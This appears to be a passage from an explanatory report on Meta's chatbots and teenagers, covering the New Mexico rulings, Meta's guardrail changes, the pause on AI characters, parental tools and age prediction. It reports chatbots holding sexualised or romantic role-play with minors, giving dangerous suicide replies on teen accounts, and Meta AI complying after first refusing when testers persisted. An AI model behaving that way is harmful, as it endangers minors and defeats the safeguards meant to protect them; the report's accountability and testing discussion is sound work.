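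New Mexico got much further than the other states, taking Meta to trial. Its lawsuit followed an undercover investigation in which Attorney General Raúl Torrez's office created decoy accounts of children aged 14 and under. Poritz (2026), in *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*, reports the state's allegations that the decoys received sexually explicit images without showing any interest in them, and that Meta's apps helped adults reach children and trade child sexual abuse material. In opening statements on 9 February 2026, a lawyer for the state told jurors that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were. Meta's lawyer replied that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards. Weeks earlier, Meta had announced that it would remove teenagers' access to AI characters.

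In March, the jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used Meta's platforms because the company had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The 75,000 figure is therefore an estimate of how many minors Meta misled about its platforms, and does not show how many of them used a chatbot.

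Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial in May, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with public health, safety or welfare. On 6 August he ruled that it had. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund, mostly for treating young people, and to make many changes over five years, rather than the fifteen the state had wanted. He reduced the sum because other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm.

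The judge devoted one paragraph of his findings of fact to chatbots. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations and why this was dangerous for minors. The judge cited eight pages of this testimony, from a transcript of more than 21,000 pages. He made no finding about how many minors in New Mexico had such conversations.

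The judge's legal reasoning on chatbots was also short. Meta had spent much of the case explaining how often teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools, yet he wrote that the company expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as intended. He concluded that Meta should have expected the misuse. This also weakens Meta's earlier complaint that The Wall Street Journal's tests were manufactured, since Meta knew that teenagers test its limits and can't treat every such test as unrealistic.

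The judge ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. Meta must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss a romantic or sexualised interaction with a minor, the use that its safety staff had objected to in 2024. The order covers romance as well as sex, so it applies to the conversations that the rulebook had allowed. Rewriting the policy would not be enough to comply, because Meta would also have to make the safeguard work.

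Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that Torrez considered the chatbot limits one of the most important parts of the ruling. But the limits cover a small population. Meta's data showed 195,453 Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, and some of them may never have talked to a chatbot. The judge wrote that his orders do not apply to WhatsApp because it doesn't recommend content or strangers to teenagers. That is a sensible reason to treat WhatsApp differently from Instagram in a case about predators, but it is irrelevant to Meta AI, which teenagers can use in either app. Read literally, the ruling would forbid a romantic conversation with Meta AI on Instagram but not on WhatsApp.

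The judge held that COPPA prevented him from ordering Meta to request personal data from children or track them passively, even to check their age. The FTC had said in early 2026 that it would not enforce COPPA against some uses of data for age checks, but he noted that this policy did not change the rule and that the agency could reverse it. He instead told Meta to improve its software for estimating age and to try to build, within two years, a model for detecting children under 13. If Meta believes that a user is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, it must treat the user as a minor until the user proves otherwise. The chatbot rule will still miss minors whom Meta's software classifies as adults.

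The ruling leaves largely unsettled whether Section 230 protects what a chatbot writes. The judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence, reasoning that the state was suing over the design of the platforms rather than over what users had posted. He did not discuss whether a message written by Meta AI counts as Meta's own speech, and the cases he relied on were about social media features, not chatbots.

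Meta said it would appeal. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if the company posts a bond. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that Meta had no deadline for introducing the changes. It is unclear whether the chatbot limits were in force by early December 2026. The judge also required Meta to file progress reports in the court record every June and December. Unless the appeal delays them, these reports could give the public more detail about Meta's compliance than the confidential answers to the FTC will.

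In a separate New Mexico case two months later, on 21 October 2026, another judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). This judgment was larger than the child safety award, but the two should not be added together because they punished different conduct.

Other states are also suing Meta over harm to young people. Twenty-nine joined a federal lawsuit filed in 2023, and eight more sued in their own courts, according to the Associated Press. The federal case centres on features that the states say addict children to Instagram and Facebook, and it predates the reporting on Meta's companion chatbots. The other states can cite New Mexico's order as an example, but they would need their own evidence about chatbots to ask for the same limits.

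MLex reported that by June 2026 at least seven states, including California, Colorado and Washington, had passed laws restricting how chatbots interact with minors. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August and warned that conflicting rules could make compliance harder without protecting children much better.

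## Meta's changes for teenage users

Meta began changing its chatbots in late August 2025, about two weeks after the Reuters story and before any authority had forced it to. Over the next year it retrained the chatbots, blocked teenagers from some of them, gave parents new tools and promised better software for estimating users' ages. Most of what the public knows about these changes comes from Meta's own announcements. These are good evidence of what the company promised and when, but much weaker evidence of how the chatbots now behave.

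### The interim measures and the revised guidelines

Meta first said it would train its chatbots not to talk to teens about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance. The change applied to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Meta also limited teens to a smaller set of AI characters. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway admitted the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new steps "interim changes".

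Limiting teens' access to AI characters is more dependable than training the chatbots, because it keeps blocked characters from saying anything harmful to them, while training only makes harmful replies less likely. The Wall Street Journal's testers had regularly got past Meta AI's refusals.

In autumn 2025 Business Insider obtained the revised guidelines that Meta's contractors were reportedly using to train its chatbots, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. The guidelines told chatbots to refuse sexual role-play involving minors, whereas the earlier rulebook described by Global News had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta, which had not released the revised guidelines, said its policies already prohibited such role-play.

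### Film ratings as a standard for chatbots

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that it had modelled its chatbots' answers to teens on film ratings. Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'* quotes Meta as saying that its AIs should not give responses that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie". PG-13 is the American rating for films that may contain material unsuitable for children under 13.

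Three days later, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that the change had started to reach English-language users in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The post gives no date for other countries. The change had still not reached Japan a year later, according to *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), a report on Meta's parental controls by the Japanese technology site CoRRiENTE.

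Meta has since played down the comparison. In April 2026, after reaching an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the trade body behind the American ratings, Meta added a note to the post. The note says that the association did not work on Meta's settings and does not endorse them, and that Meta's moderation systems are "not the same as a movie ratings board".

The film standard gives parents a rough idea of what to expect, but it doesn't suit a chatbot very well. Raters can watch a finished film, but they can't review all of a chatbot's replies in advance because it writes new ones for every user. Romance in a chat also involves the teenager directly, so a declaration of love that would be unremarkable in a film for 13-year-olds may be inappropriate when a chatbot addresses it to a 13-year-old.

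Mosseri and Wang wrote that teens could use only a limited group of AI characters focused on topics such as education, sports and hobbies, "not romance". They set no equivalent limit for Meta AI, so its refusal of romance seems to depend on the training Meta announced in August.

Meta's description of its self-harm rule was also looser than the August version. AI characters would now avoid "age-inappropriate discussions" of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, and would direct teens to expert help when appropriate. This is probably a better rule, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all may fail a teenager who is asking for help. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because they have to judge whether each discussion was appropriate.

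### The parental controls of October 2025

In the same post, Mosseri and Wang previewed three tools for parents. Parents would be able to turn off a teen's one-on-one chats with all AI characters, block specific characters, and see which topics the teen discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. Meta planned to start releasing the tools on Instagram early in 2026, in English, in the same four countries. Parents could already limit a teen's total time on an app, including time spent talking to AIs, to as little as 15 minutes a day.

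The plan partly reversed Zuckerberg's reported rejection of parental controls in 2024. The new switch would let parents turn off the AI characters, but Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that they would still not be able to turn off Meta AI.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media had complained to senators a month earlier that parents could not turn off Meta AI. Mosseri and Wang wrote in their post that the assistant would remain available to offer "helpful information and educational opportunities" with protections suited to the user's age. That is a fair argument for offering Meta AI to teenagers, but it doesn't explain why a parent shouldn't be able to refuse it. Meta also left parents unable to turn off a product that had already done badly in The Wall Street Journal's tests.

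### The pause on AI characters

Before those switches for AI characters arrived, Meta announced on 23 January 2026 that it was "temporarily pausing" teens' access to the characters worldwide, starting "in the coming weeks". The pause covered everyone who had given Meta a teen birthdate, as well as people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction software identified as probable teens. They could still use Meta AI, so the pause fell short of Markey's September request that Meta keep minors away from all its chatbots.

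Meta said it was building a new version of its characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. This explains why the controls were late, but not why teens had to lose the existing characters in the meantime. Meta had said that teens could reach only a small group of characters that kept to harmless subjects. It may have doubted how well those limits worked, or wanted to remove a liability before the New Mexico trial, which opened less than three weeks later, but its announcement does not directly support either explanation.

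Pausing teenagers' access to its AI characters was the strongest step Meta took, because it didn't depend on a chatbot following its training in every conversation. Outsiders could also check it by opening a teen account and looking for the characters.

The planned teen version would give age-appropriate responses and keep to education, sport and hobbies, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026). Meta said it had already limited teens' characters to those subjects in October, so the parental controls would be the main addition.

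Meta appears not to have released this version by early December 2026. In mid-July, its post about the pause still did not mention a relaunch. On 10 August, Meta (2024) updated its original announcement of AI Studio to say that people could no longer create or edit AI characters because the company was concentrating on products powered by Muse Spark, its newer AI model. Existing characters would stay active and move to Meta's latest model infrastructure. The update does not mention teens.

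The August change matters for minors whom Meta mistakes for adults, since they can presumably still talk to the old characters. Those characters may also behave differently on a new model, which would make tests from 2025 a poor guide to their current responses.

Meta is still releasing AI products for young users. In late October 2026 it launched Waddle World, an app that offers children a "Tamagotchi-style pet raising" experience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*). Tamagotchis are small electronic pets that need regular attention from their owners. It is unclear whether the AI pets can hold a conversation, and Waddle World does not appear to be the promised replacement for the characters.

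### What parents can now see

Of the three tools previewed in October 2025, only the list of topics has clearly reached parents. Meta launched it on 23 April 2026 (American Bazaar, 2026) for parents who supervise teens' accounts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), an "Insights" tab shows the topics a teen has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days, including School, Entertainment, Lifestyle, and Health and Wellbeing. Parents can't read the conversation, but they can see its topic even if Meta AI refused to answer.

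When a teenager asks about one sub-topic, the tab shows parents the main topic and all its possible sub-topics, according to Meta's help page, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Health and Wellbeing, for example, includes fitness, physical health and mental health, so a question about a sprained ankle could produce the same entry as one about depression. The tab also lists no more than ten topics, and Meta may leave out messages that are too short or too vague to categorise.

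Meta promised to bring the tab to other countries "in the coming weeks", but did not launch it worldwide until 5 October 2026, more than five months later. The same day, Meta extended the tab to its separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Parents can also move a teen from the default 13+ setting to Limited Content, which further restricts what the teen can talk about. Meta's announcements list Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and the Meta AI app, but not WhatsApp, where teenagers can also use Meta AI.

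Since 16 July 2026, Meta has notified supervising parents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada if a teen's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) reports that an AI system flags a conversation and a person reviews it before Meta sends the alert, along with advice from experts. If the teen's intent is unclear, Meta says it will "err on the side of caution". It is also building a way to contact emergency services when a user seems to be at imminent risk.

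Human review should reduce false alarms, but it also means Meta's reviewers read some of a teenager's most private conversations. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety organisation ConnectSafely and had advocated alerts, said in Meta's announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), that the company had struck "the right balance" between privacy and informing parents. His endorsement doesn't show how often the system misses a teen in danger. Meta expected to offer the alerts worldwide by the end of 2026.

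None of these tools is designed to tell parents about the sexual or romantic chatbot conversations that started the scrutiny. The alerts cover suicide and self-harm. Meta's example topics for the Insights tab don't include romance, and a parent who saw "Entertainment" or "Writing" there would have no reason to suspect role-play.

The tools also depend on parents signing up for supervision. Meta had set the same condition for its alerts about suicide-related searches on Instagram, as PBS (2026) reported in February. Meta says the number of American teens under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it gives no total, so the share of teens covered is unclear.

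Meta has set up an AI Wellbeing Expert Council to advise on its products for teens. The members include experts in suicide prevention, youth and responsible AI, and Meta says they helped develop the Insights tab. Meta describes their role as giving input and does not say they can block a release, though they may well improve the products. According to the old rulebook, Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved it, so expert involvement does not guarantee sensible rules.

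### Tests on teen accounts

Common Sense Media's tests are still the most relevant independent ones. Its testers got some explicit role-play and dangerous replies about suicide on teen accounts. The suicide test came before the film-rating standard, the pause and the alerts, since Torney had described it to the Senate by mid-September 2025.

Such early tests can't reveal whether the later measures worked, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Meta has since repeated them.

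A useful repeat would not be very difficult. Testers could open accounts with birthdates between 13 and 17, run the same set of conversations several times on each, and count the replies that break Meta's stated rules. They would need long conversations as well as single questions, because in earlier tests Meta AI complied after first refusing when testers persisted. This would measure the failure rate only under test conditions, but Meta could publish the rate for real conversations.

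### False birthdates and errors in age prediction

All the protections for teens depend on Meta knowing who is a teen. A 15-year-old who registers as a 25-year-old can use the chatbots available to adults unless the age prediction software detects the false age. The January pause would keep a ten-year-old who registers as a 14-year-old away from AI characters, because the account has a teen birthdate, but the child could still use Meta AI despite being under its minimum age.

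The software can miss a teen, who then keeps an adult's access, or mistake an adult for a teen, in which case the adult loses access to AI characters. If Meta acts on weaker evidence, it will catch more teens but also restrict more adults, which gives it a commercial reason to be cautious.

Meta's announcements about these safeguards give no error rates, and a single accuracy figure would not be enough to judge them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 2,000 accounts with adult birthdates belong to teens. Software that caught 80% of the teens and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would restrict 80 teens and 95 adults. It would classify about 94% of the accounts correctly but leave 20 teens with access to the chatbots available to adults. Outsiders would need both error rates and an estimate of how many teens pose as adults.

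Outsiders can't easily measure these rates. Age prediction relies on signals in an account's activity, and a new account run by an adult tester will not look much like one a teenager has used for years. Meta has the data to measure the rates properly, because it could compare its predictions with the ages of users who later prove their age.

In an agreement with 52 attorneys general announced on 26 August, Meta (2026) promised stronger technology to find children under 13 and to identify users aged 13 to 17 who give an adult birthdate. It also agreed to pay about $18 billion over ten years, although some $5.3 billion of that depends on what YouTube and TikTok do. The agreement needed a court's approval to take effect. New Mexico, which had won its own court order three weeks earlier, is not listed as a participant.

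Meta argues that it can't solve the problem alone and that app stores should verify users' ages and pass the information on. One check by an app store could protect a teenager across many apps. But the approach would shift much of the work to companies such as Apple and Google, and it would not by itself cover people who use Meta's chatbots through a web browser.

The agreement's other protections may not apply to the chatbots. Teens will get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., but neither covers direct messages. Instagram users can start AI chats from the app's messaging screen, and Meta did not say in its announcement whether those chats count as direct messages. If they do, teenagers could still talk to Meta AI on Instagram during the overnight block.

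An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years and report to the states. The auditor could provide the first outside measurement of how well Meta detects teenagers who lie about their age. But the announcement includes no commitment to publish the reports, and it does not mention chatbots, so the auditor may not have to test how Meta AI responds to teenagers.
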